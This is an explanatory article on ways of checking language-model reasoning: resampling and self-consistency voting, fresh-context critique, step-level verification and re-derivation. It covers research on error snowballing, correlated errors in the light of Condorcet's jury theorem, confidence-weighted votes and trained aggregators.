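# Checking AI reasoning with independent attempts: resampling, fresh-context critique, step-level verification and re-derivation

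## Why is one chain of reasoning risky, and when do several help?

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Current models usually write out intermediate steps before they answer a hard question. A chain of reasoning is such a sequence of steps from a question to a conclusion, and it can be many thousands of tokens long.

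A chain of reasoning can go wrong at any step, and later steps build on earlier ones. Four kinds of method are meant to make the conclusion depend less on one chain. Resampling runs the same model again on the same question. Its best-known form, self-consistency, samples several chains and returns the most common final answer. In fresh-context critique, another instance of the model reviews the argument without seeing the conversation or reasoning that produced it. Step-level verification looks for the first step that is false or does not follow from the earlier ones. Independent re-derivation starts again from the question or premises alone, with the first chain and its result hidden. Each method helps only if the second attempt does not repeat the first attempt's mistake, which depends a good deal on where the mistakes come from.

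### Building on a mistake

A model picks each token based on its context, which is everything that comes before that token, including the model's own earlier output. The model can write "wait, that was wrong", but the wrong line stays in the context and keeps affecting the probabilities of later tokens. Developers first train models to predict how existing text continues. Existing text is mostly coherent, so a paragraph that opens with "No" usually goes on to give reasons for "No". A model that has opened with a mistaken "No" therefore tends to give reasons for it too.

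Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave this effect its name. They put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to two OpenAI models of the time, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some questions asked whether a number is prime, some whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and some whether a list of flights connects two cities. Models of this type cannot reliably work out such answers in the computation behind a single token, yet the very first token was "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. GPT-4 got about 17% of the questions right. (Each set had the same correct answer throughout, so a lean towards "Yes" or "No" could sink a whole set.)

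After answering that 9677 is not prime, GPT-4 offered the factorisation 13 × 745, which is in fact 9685. Asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it answered no. Across all three sets, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims when the researchers presented them alone in a new session, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. Most of these false claims therefore came from the text the models had already written, rather than from gaps in what they had learned.

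Those two models are now outdated, and even then, telling them to reason step by step before answering removed most of the errors. The mechanism remained, however, and in about 95% of the cases that GPT-4 still got wrong, the chain contained the same kind of snowballed claim.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) later isolated the effect more cleanly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total, a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They then edited the conversation history to make a chosen share of the model's earlier answers wrong. The larger that share, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. In models with over 200 billion parameters, the length of the history alone mostly stopped reducing accuracy, but errors in the history still reduced it. The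 paper calls this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) reports an even simpler case. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to number a series of records, and it made no counting errors over 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's history by 10. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number, even though the correct count was one line further up. When Serval put an exact reminder of the true count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

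Both experiments used models that answer directly. Models trained to write a long chain before each answer did much better. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 in its "thinking" mode was unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. Its chains did not refer back to those answers, and it worked on each turn afresh. Deleting the history also helped the direct-answer models, which suggests that models do better when they don't rely on earlier wrong answers.

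This protection does not extend to mistakes inside the chain that the model is still writing. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the text of a correct solution to a competition problem, shifted its answer by 1 or 10, and inserted the result as the first step of a new chain. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached the right answer 94.8% of the time with the unaltered text but only 28.5% with the altered text. Qwen3-8B fell from 71.4% to 37.0%. Accuracy dropped even though both models can backtrack. However, the inserted text was close to a finished solution, which makes it more likely to mislead a model than an ordinary slip in a first step.

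### How much does one slip cost?

By a simple calculation, long chains of reasoning seem likely to fail. If a chain has 20 steps, each independently correct with probability 0.95, and any wrong step spoils the result, the chance of a correct conclusion is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In 2023 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, applied the same reasoning to single tokens and concluded that language models that generate text one token at a time were doomed on long outputs.

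The same arithmetic also means that small gains in reliability per step allow much longer chains, as Sinha and colleagues stress. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chain's success rate falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 14 steps at 95% reliability, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. In their 2025 tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 added up 2,176 dictionary values in a single turn with at least 80% success, which by the same calculation requires about 99.99% reliability per step.

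The calculation wrongly assumes that every step has the same, independent chance of failure and that errors are never repaired. Self-conditioning makes a chain less reliable than calculated, because one error raises the odds of the next, but two other factors make it more reliable.

One is that steps are not equally risky. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that long-range correctness hangs on a small set of key tokens, perhaps 5% to 10% of the total, such as factual claims, logical operators and changes of topic. Grammar and the surrounding text more or less settle the rest. They replace the single error rate with two:

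P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Here n is the number of tokens, k is the number of key tokens, and e_key and e_non are the error rates for key and other tokens. If each of 100 tokens has a 1% error rate, the chance of an answer with no errors is 37%. If nine key tokens have a 5% error rate and the other 91 have almost none, the chance is 63%. On this view, errors also cluster, because the text after a wrong choice at a key token is fluent and consistent with that choice. This fits what Zhang and colleagues saw.

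This model is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The estimated share of key tokens comes largely from measuring how much a token's predictability depends on distant text, and a token can depend on distant text without being a place where reasoning fails. A constant share of key tokens would also still produce exponential decay, only at a slower rate. Avoiding that decay requires the number of key tokens, k, to grow more slowly than the text, which is still a hypothesis. Arbuzov and colleagues call their model a synthesis and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and both error rates on the same benchmark. Resampling a chain from successive points is a more direct way to find where its reasoning changes course.

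The sum also leaves out the chance that a model recovers from an error. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step of a correct chain, cut off everything after it and made the model continue. With Google's small Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on hard reasoning puzzles. When two people relabelled a random sample by hand, the puzzle figure dropped to 24%, but the order of the three stayed the same. The reasoning-trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had far lower rates on the general-knowledge questions (2.7%) and the puzzles (16.8%), but not on grade-school mathematics (5.1%).

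Low rates do not always mean that the model caught the mistake. On the grade-school problems, Gemma mostly went on to the right answer as if the altered step were not there, so the written step had little effect on the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports a similar result from researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, who found that between 30% and 60% of the steps in open reasoning models' chains had minimal effect on the answer. An error in such a step does little harm. Steps start to matter, and errors in them start to carry through to the answer, as questions approach the limit of what the model can do, which is also where a user most needs a check.

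Models correct fewer mistakes by rechecking their answers than their written reasoning suggests. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) marked every point where eight reasoning models reached a candidate answer on five sets of mathematics problems. Over 90% of the rechecking that followed only confirmed the existing answer, and mostly under 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The extra text raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. However, the study did not count corrections made before the first candidate answer. Switching answers can help in other settings. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracks models that reason internally without writing text. Their favoured answer switched partway through in 32% of cases, and those cases were more accurate than the rest.

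Researchers disagree about whether early or late errors do more harm. In Jia and Mu's tests, altering a step a quarter of the way through a chain led to a wrong answer 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for a step three quarters through, partly because an early error can affect more later steps. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) found the opposite when arithmetic operators were swapped, with the loss of accuracy growing from about 70% at the earliest position to 81% at the last. This may be because a model can still compensate for an early error but has committed itself by the later steps. The type of error and the task probably explain some of the difference. For now, there is no good reason to skip checking either the early or the late steps.

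### What a vote needs

Models normally pick each token with some randomness, so a second run on the same question produces a different chain. If the two runs slip in different places, comparing them is informative, and the theory of how informative is much older than computers. The Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out, a group chooses between two options by majority, and the theorem has two conditions:

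- Competence: each voter is right with the same probability p, and p is greater than one half.
- Independence: whether one voter is right has no bearing on the probability that another is.

Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 100%. With p = 0.6, a majority of three voters is right 65% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. If p is below one half, the chance instead falls toward zero as voters are added. With p = 0.4, a majority of 101 voters is right only about 2% of the time. When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, provided that the wrong votes are scattered among the others.

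Separate runs of a model may fail the independence condition even though they cannot influence one another, because common causes can correlate their errors. The Encyclopedia's entry warns of the same problem with human voters. People who never speak to each other still vote alike if they have read the same misleading evidence, learned the same concepts or sat in the same noisy room.

Statisticians can put a price on this. Score each of N attempts 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let σ² be the variance of one score and ρ the correlation between the scores of any two attempts, so that ρ measures their tendency to fail on the same questions. The variance of the sum contains N terms of σ² and N(N−1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

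(σ²/N) × (1 + (N−1)ρ)

Fully independent attempts would give σ²/N. The correlated set therefore has the same scatter as a smaller number of independent attempts, its effective number of votes:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) applies this formula to language models in a mathematics competition, with ρ = 0.3 as an illustration. Eight attempts then count as 8/3.1, or about 2.6, independent votes. As N grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so no number of attempts counts as more than about 3.3.

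| Error correlation ρ | Value of 8 attempts | Value of 64 attempts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 64 | none |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At ρ = 0.3, going from 8 attempts to 64 takes eight times as much compute and adds about two thirds of a vote. Lowering ρ to 0.1 with 8 attempts adds two votes. Making attempts more different is usually a better use of effort than making more of them, as long as the different attempts are not also worse.

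The effective number describes the scatter of an average but does not directly give the chance that a majority is right. To see how correlation affects that chance, suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time on three quarters of them. The remaining quarter contain something misleading, and the model is right on those only 20% of the time. A single attempt is then right 65% of the time overall, and ρ is about 0.3. With nine independent votes, each right 65% of the time, the majority would be correct 83% of the time. With nine votes from this model, the majority is correct 74% of the time. More votes cannot raise that above 75%, because they make the majority almost certainly right on the straightforward questions but almost certainly wrong on the misleading ones.

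The Encyclopedia's entry describes the same problem as a tension between Condorcet's two conditions, competence and independence. Once we fix everything the attempts have in common, they may well be independent. But some of the situations we fix this way are misleading, and in those each attempt is less likely to be right than a coin flip. The theorem requires both conditions to hold at the same level, whereas here competence holds on average over many questions and independence holds within each question.

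### What attempts have in common

Separate attempts by language models can share several causes of error. Two continuations of the same half-finished chain share the text already written. Attempts given the same wording of a question share any ambiguity or false presupposition in it. Attempts by the same model share its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the probability of each next token. Even models from different companies can share training data, since developers draw on much of the same public text, so several models can learn the same popular misconception.

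Each of the four methods removes some of these and leaves others in place.

| Method | Text already written | Wording | Weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling from the question | removes it | keeps it | keeps them | keeps it |
| Fresh-context critique | removes the reasoning behind the argument, keeps the argument | usually keeps it | keeps them, unless another model is the critic | mostly keeps it |
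| Step-level verification | keeps the steps under review | keeps it | replaces them, if the verifier is a separate model | mostly keeps it |
| Independent re-derivation | removes it, including the result | can replace it | keeps them, unless another model does the work | mostly keeps it |

Resampling addresses only one source of error, mistakes already in the chain, and only if each run starts from the question. A run that restarts halfway through inherits every mistake before that point. The snowballing experiments are good evidence that this source matters, since the same models rejected most of their false claims in a fresh session, without the surrounding text. GPT-4 still failed to reject 13% of its false claims, and ChatGPT 33%. Some of those failures may be chance, but others presumably come from the weights, and another sample from the same weights is unlikely to correct them. Arbuzov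 and colleagues similarly distinguish slips of reasoning, which vary from sample to sample, from missing knowledge, which makes every sample fail in the same way.

A fresh-context critic doesn't see the false starts and conversation that led to an argument, or any hints about which answer the user wanted. But it still has to read the argument, so a persuasive wrong step could mislead it. If it has the same weights as the model that wrote the argument, it may also miss the kinds of error it would have made itself. Step-level verification shows the checker the same text in smaller pieces, but developers often use a process reward model for this. This is a separate model trained to score each step of a chain and not only the final answer, so at least some of its weights differ from those of the model that wrote the chain.

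Re-derivation can make attempts the most independent, because a different model can start from a reworded question without seeing the first result. The two models still share most of their training data, and researchers can measure how much correlation remains between them. Only a different kind of checker avoids this shared influence entirely. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is software that checks every step of a formally written proof using fixed logical rules rather than anything learned from the internet. It can confirm that a formal proof is valid, but not that the formal statement captures the intended question.

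### Questions without an answer key

Nearly all of the experiments above rely on someone knowing the right answer, such as whether a number is prime or a running total is 212. According to Quanta Magazine, AI researchers call coding and mathematics "verifiable domains", where one can check whether code runs or a proof is correct. This makes it possible to count how often a model is right, estimate p and ρ, and test whether a checking method improves accuracy enough to justify the extra computation.

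A conceptual question has no accessible answer key and no agreed method of settling it. One example is whether creating a miserable life is worse than failing to create a happy one. Philosophers can still make progress on it by showing that one answer conflicts with a principle its defenders also hold, or that a well-known argument uses a word in two senses. An unsolved problem in mathematics is different because everyone agrees that a valid proof would settle it.

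Jury theorems assume that one option is correct by a standard independent of the vote, and it is disputed whether every philosophical question meets that requirement. Even if they all do, p and ρ are statistics about right and wrong answers, so nobody can compute them without an answer key. We can still observe how often attempts agree. But in the yes-or-no example above, about four attempts in five agree whether the question is straightforward or misleading, so we can't tell from the votes alone which kind of question it is.

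## How well does sampling many chains and voting work?

Self-consistency, which means sampling many chains and voting on the answer, is one of the most common ways to use extra computation on a hard problem. It needs no critic, verifier or further training. The first results, from 2022, were impressive. Recent results are mixed, but they show fairly clearly what determines whether voting helps.

### The method and its first results

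Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method, which works as follows:

1. Ask the model to reason step by step and then state its answer in a fixed form, such as "The answer is 18".
2. Sample m chains at a temperature above zero. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs give essentially the same chain. At higher settings, less probable tokens get a larger share.
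3. Extract the final answer from each chain and ignore the reasoning.
4. Return the answer that occurs most often.

In symbols, if a_i is the answer of chain i, self-consistency returns

â = argmax_a Σ_i 1(a_i = a)

where 1(a_i = a) is 1 if chain i gave the answer a and 0 if it did not, so the sum counts the votes for a.

Wang and colleagues sampled 40 chains per question. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with a single chain to 74.4%. A much weaker model, UL2-20B, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Those models are long outdated, but the method still rests on Wang and colleagues' assumption that correct chains tend to reach the same answer, even by different routes, while wrong chains go wrong in different ways.

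### The right answer only has to be the commonest

Suppose that 40% of a model's chains get a question right and that six wrong answers each appear in 10% of chains. In 40 chains, the right answer gets about 16 votes and each wrong answer about 4, so the vote is right about 99% of the time. Now suppose instead that one wrong answer appears in 50% of chains and other wrong answers make up the remaining 10%. The right answer still gets about 16 votes, but the most common wrong answer gets about 20. The vote is then right only about a quarter of the time, and only about 15% of the time with 100 chains, while a single chain is still right 40% of the time.

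Voting therefore needs the right answer to have a plurality (more votes than any other answer), not necessarily a majority. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) makes the same point, noting that models of voting that count votes only as right or wrong underestimate how well voting works on open-ended questions. Wrong votes can't scatter on a yes-or-no question, and they can scatter only a little on a question with four options.

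Sampling more chains makes the vote converge on the answer the model gives most often. Whether this raises accuracy depends on how often that answer is correct.

### Where voting still gains

Voting over many chains often improves accuracy on competition mathematics. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) voted over 512 chains per problem with several open reasoning models. Voting raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B from 78.9% to 92.9% on the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). It raised Qwen3-8B from 68% to 82% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), although the extra chains used 100 million tokens for that one set of problems. The answers in these contests are mostly numbers, so chains that go wrong can easily give different answers from one another. But voting also helped on four-option questions, raising an 8-billion-parameter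 DeepSeek model from 62.8% to 72.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

Voting helps less when a strong model already gets most questions right. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports results from sampling several models five times on each of 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. Frontier models gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of the questions. When they were wrong, they typically gave the same wrong answer every time, so voting could not correct it. For GPT-5, voting corrected 18 of the 1,037 answers and spoiled none. Small models were unanimous on only 35% to 45% of questions, and voting raised their accuracy by 3.9 to 4.9 percentage points. It also spoiled some of their correct answers. For one 7-billion-parameter model, voting corrected 98 answers and spoiled 58.

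*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) suggests why stronger models gain less from voting. As models grow, errors that vary from sample to sample become much rarer, but errors repeated in every sample do not, and some become more common, so voting cannot fix a growing share of the errors that remain. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that gains level off early in modern models and that accuracy sometimes falls as chains are added. It attributes the fall to noise on problems that the model had already solved. Accuracy would also fall on questions where a wrong answer is slightly more common than the right one, because a small vote still gets some of them right by luck and a large one does not.

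### Reasoning makes errors more alike

Reasoning models might repeat their mistakes because they reason, or because they differ from other models in size and training data. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, separated these explanations by comparing Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off. The weights are the same in both modes, but the model writes a long chain before its answer only when reasoning is on.

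Althoubi ran this comparison at two sizes, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and added four models from other families. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times, producing 74,944 samples. The problems came from three competition mathematics sets (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) and two multiple-choice sets, GPQA-Diamond and the ten-option MMLU-Pro.

The main measure is the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the same problem are identical. If a model gives n wrong answers to problem p, and n_a of them are the particular wrong answer a, then

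C(p) = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

For five wrong answers, the index is 0 if they all differ, 1 if they are all the same, and (4 × 3)/(5 × 4), or 0.6, if four are the same and one differs. Althoubi averaged the index over all problems with at least two wrong answers.

The index rose in all ten comparisons when reasoning was switched on. The table also shows the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right. On the remaining problems, the right answer nearly always wins the vote, regardless of how the wrong answers are distributed.

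| Problems and model size | Collision index, reasoning off → on | Share of problems mostly wrong, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 8B | 0.379 → 0.509 | 0.114 → 0.034 |
| MATH-500, 32B | 0.297 → 0.487 | 0.118 → 0.030 |
| AIME, 8B | 0.141 → 0.263 | 0.798 → 0.170 |
| AIME, 32B | 0.096 → 0.193 | 0.787 → 0.139 |
| AMC, 8B | 0.218 → 0.253 | 0.305 → 0.060 |
| AMC, 32B | 0.163 → 0.594 | 0.314 → 0.048 |
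| GPQA-Diamond, 8B | 0.650 → 0.771 | 0.470 → 0.339 |
| GPQA-Diamond, 32B | 0.609 → 0.744 | 0.388 → 0.273 |
| MMLU-Pro, 8B | 0.601 → 0.748 | 0.214 → 0.150 |
| MMLU-Pro, 32B | 0.590 → 0.771 | 0.186 → 0.114 |

On MATH-500, the 8B model produced 522 different answers with reasoning off and 339 with it on. On the multiple-choice sets, where the number of possible answers cannot change, the wrong votes were concentrated on fewer options with reasoning on. A fixed bias toward option C, for example, would not explain this, because the weights and the prompt were the same in both modes.

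A model makes fewer mistakes when it reasons, so its index comes from a smaller and harder set of problems, which could explain the rise. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. One of the ten comparisons had too few such problems, but the other nine still showed a rise, with a median of 0.124 compared with 0.133 before. The individual estimates are noisy (four of the original ten are compatible with no change), so the evidence lies in their consistent direction. Only one model family had the switch, but the other models fit the pattern on MATH-500, where all four reasoning models had a higher index than all four non-reasoning ones.

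More concentrated errors should make voting less useful, but the overall effect is close to nil. The share of problems that the models mostly got wrong fell from 0.369 to 0.136 on average, so the scatter of errors could matter on far fewer problems. Even these figures overstate how many problems voting can affect, because they include problems that no sample got right. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed a quarter of the errors in both groups. This was a gain of 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the others, because the reasoning models had only about a third as many errors to correct.

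The hard problems show some sign of the expected harm. When at least one sample was right but most were wrong, voting picked the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the other models. The difference could be due to chance, because there were so few problems of this kind for reasoning models.

In Althoubi's results on MATH-500, Qwen3-8B was more accurate with one chain with reasoning on than with a vote over eight chains with reasoning off, and it used fewer tokens. The single chain was right 94.8% of the time and used about 5,250 tokens, while the vote was right 89.4% of the time and used about 9,600 in total. In the stylised model of *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, voting does better than one longer chain using the same compute when the correlation between samples is 0 or 0.2, but worse when it is 0.5 or 0.8.

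### How a vote can hurt most questions and still raise the average

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, compared the accuracy of a single random sample with that of a 64-sample vote on each GPQA-Diamond question. Two small models without a reasoning mode, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered every question at least 64 times. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Before looking at 151 of the 198 questions, Bahuguna publicly predicted that voting would lower accuracy on at least a third of them, and the share was well above a third for both models.

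Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The average can rise even when losses are more common than gains, because the gains are larger. If 30% of samples are right and 45% share a wrong answer, voting over many samples lowers accuracy on that question from 30% to nearly zero. If 40% are right and no other answer is as common, voting raises accuracy from 40% to nearly 100%, which is enough to offset two such losses. In the experiment, the largest loss was 47 percentage points and the largest gain was 70.

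Someone who only wants as many correct answers as possible across a set of questions should therefore still vote, even with these models. The harm matters more to someone who has a single hard question and treats the vote as confirmation. It is unclear how far the result extends to stronger models. Llama scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and the reasoning models that Fu and colleagues tested gained several points or more from voting on the same benchmark. Bahuguna tried to include three reasoning models, but could not get comparable results from them through a paid service on a small budget.

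### What a large majority is worth

Voting can settle on a wrong answer, so one safeguard is to trust the result only when nearly all the chains agree. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this on 265,000 answers, with 50 samples per question, collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. The models were three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which answers without a long hidden chain of reasoning.

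In every set of results, agreement correlated positively with correctness, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. But high agreement was most misleading for the largest model, GPT-4.1. It reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of its GPQA-Diamond results, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. GPT-4.1-mini's answers agreed less often, and 36% of its high-agreement answers to the same questions were wrong. The mini model was also slightly more accurate overall.

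These numbers are uncertain because participants wrote their own prompts, nobody logged the exact model versions, and the answer key may be wrong for some GPQA questions. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed model versions and again found higher agreement without higher accuracy. A small check on newer Claude models, with only ten samples for each of 48 questions, was consistent with this. When at least 80% of samples agreed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36% of the time.

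Part of the agreement came from the order of the options rather than their content. Ding reordered the same four options and sampled again. GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer was right on 50% of 48 questions before the shuffle and 29% after. GPT-4.1 fell less, from 46% to 39%. With so few questions, both drops could partly be chance. Stronger evidence is that mini's majority settled on the same content under every ordering for only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's for 56%. Both models also chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, when an even spread would be 25%. Fifty chains that see the options in the same order share such a bias, which makes them agree more often.

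Agreement is still useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In a simulation on the same data, Ding stopped once a consensus had formed, which used 60% fewer samples with no more errors. Stopping early only requires that further chains would not change the winner, so a consensus can be enough to stop sampling without being enough to trust the answer.

### Why cheap signals do not show when voting will hurt

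With a perfect rule for choosing how many samples to use on each question, the two models Bahuguna tested would have scored about 49% and 44%, compared with 37% and 31% from always voting. These upper limits are somewhat too high because the same samples were used to set the rule and to score it. Applying such a rule requires recognising when the model's most common answer is wrong, which is close to knowing the right answer. Bahuguna tested three signals that need almost no extra compute, and each failed for a different reason.

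The first was agreement among the samples. If at least 75% of eight initial samples agreed, the rule returned their answer, and otherwise it took a vote over 64. For Qwen, the rule was 36.8% accurate, compared with 36.9% for always voting, and used about a third fewer samples. Agreement measures how strongly a model favours one answer, but that answer may be wrong, since good multiple-choice questions include tempting wrong answers. On the questions where Qwen's samples agreed most, its most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, lower than on the questions where its samples agreed least. Bahuguna calls this failure unexplained. Neither of Bahuguna's models had a reasoning mode, so Althoubi's proposed explanation, that reasoning concentrates errors, cannot apply here.

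The second signal was token entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Low entropy should mean the model is sure. But Bahuguna's rule averaged entropy over the whole chain of about 600 tokens, only one of which was the answer, so the average almost entirely measured how predictable the prose was.

Bahuguna then looked at the answer token alone and measured the gap between the probability of the chosen letter and that of the next best one. This signal was saturated. Even in samples that disagreed with the model's usual answer, the chosen letter typically had odds of at least 780 million to one. The chain apparently settles the answer before the model writes the letter, and does so just as firmly when the reasoning has gone wrong.

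Over the whole benchmark, right answers had a large answer-token gap slightly more often than wrong answers did, but the difference disappeared among samples for the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this can happen. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones, and it reports 95% confidence in every answer to an easy question and 5% in every answer to a hard one. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated because it matches the model's accuracy, but it can't help you choose between two answers to the same question because both have the same score.

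### Weighting votes by confidence

Whether giving confident chains a larger vote helps depends on the same distinction. Wang and colleagues had already tried weighting each chain by the probability the model assigned to it. This didn't help PaLM, which scored 74.1% on GSM8K with weighted votes and 74.4% with equal votes, because it assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong chains.

The best case for weighting comes from Taubenfeld and colleagues. After each chain, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and took the probability of a "yes" as the confidence score c_i. Each chain's vote then had the weight

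w_i = exp(c_i/T) / Σ_j exp(c_j/T)

where T is a constant that they tuned for each model. A very large T gives all chains equal votes, while a T near zero lets the single most confident chain decide. Over nine models and four datasets, 10 weighted chains did as well as 18.6 unweighted ones on average. With the same number of chains, however, weighting raised accuracy by only about 1%. When one chain was right and another was wrong on the same question, the right one had the higher confidence 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The best-calibrated way of asking for confidence managed only 52% and was the least useful for voting.

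Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes with eight newer models on five sets of problems. None of the 280 combinations was significantly more accurate than plain voting after Althoubi corrected for the number of tests. Without the correction, five looked significant, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance. The weighted vote picked the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time, and the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of the cases where they differed. One signal, the probability of the answer token, was higher for right answers in Qwen3-8B with reasoning off but higher for wrong answers with reasoning on.

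The two studies conflict less than they appear to. A 1% gain in accuracy would be hard to detect in most of Althoubi's tests, and Althoubi did not test whether weighting reaches the same accuracy with fewer chains. Weighting could therefore reduce the number of chains needed even though it barely changes the accuracy of an eight-chain vote.

Discarding low-confidence chains is more drastic than weighting chains by confidence, and its results vary. Fu and colleagues found that weighting 512 chains by average confidence never changed accuracy by more than half a point. When they kept only the 10% of chains that were most confident in their final 2,048 tokens, accuracy on the HMMT problems rose from 69.6% to 83.9% for the DeepSeek model but fell from 92.9% to 88.9% for GPT-OSS-120B. If a model is confidently wrong, the filter removes the chains that could have outvoted the error. *Confidence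 Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports weaker results from the same filter with 128 chains, which leaves only about 13 to vote.

Web research is the clearest exception. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, ran models eight times on BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find online. With GLM-4.7-Flash, weighting votes by the model's stated confidence raised accuracy from 32.7% to 50.7%. Two larger models gained 6 and 13 points. Perhaps a model has better grounds for confidence here because it can see whether its search found a page that confirms the answer.

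### Answers that cannot be counted

Plain voting needs answers that a program can match exactly. Two essays or lists of recommendations are almost never identical, so every answer would get one vote.

*Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) gets round this by putting all the sampled responses into one prompt and asking the model to select the most consistent one. If the responses are lists of names, the model can choose the list whose names recur most often in the others. On GSM8K, this did almost as well as counting (90.2% against 90.4% for Google's PaLM 2-L). On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, it raised the share of truthful free-form answers from 62.1% to 67.7%. Going from 8 responses to 16 lowered the GSM8K score, probably because the model handled the longer prompt poorly and miscounted.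 The method shares the main weakness of voting, which is that the most typical response can be wrong.

Other methods ask a model to judge the reasoning and overrule the vote where necessary. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) proposes counting rescues, where the override replaces a wrong answer with a right one, separately from regressions, where it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Papers do not always report both. In *PoTRE* (2026), for example, a final step in which a model reads the competing arguments found the right answer in 22% to 41% of cases where wrong answers had outvoted it. A plain vote fails in all of these cases, so the figure cannot include regressions.

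Training can improve this judgement. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to read eight solutions to a problem and write a final one. They told the model that any, all or none of the solutions might be correct, and instructed it to fix mistakes and combine useful ideas. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model whenever its final answer matched the answer key. The table shows percentage accuracy when the solutions came from the untrained version of the same model.

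| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One chain | 35.7 | 22.8 |
| Plain vote over eight | 45.9 | 26.7 |
| Highest score from a 72B reward model | 40.4 | 22.0 |
| Untrained aggregator | 44.9 | 27.9 |
| Trained aggregator | 50.0 | 32.1 |
| At least one of the eight is right | 61.4 | 44.3 |

Without training, the aggregator did about as well as voting. Choosing the solution scored highest by a much larger reward model, which rates whole solutions, did worse than voting. The trained aggregator closed between a quarter and a third of the gap between voting and a perfect choice among the eight solutions. It gained most where the leading answer had few votes and matched voting where the lead was large. It also helped with solutions from the stronger Qwen3-8B, although it beat voting by only one point on AIME 2025.

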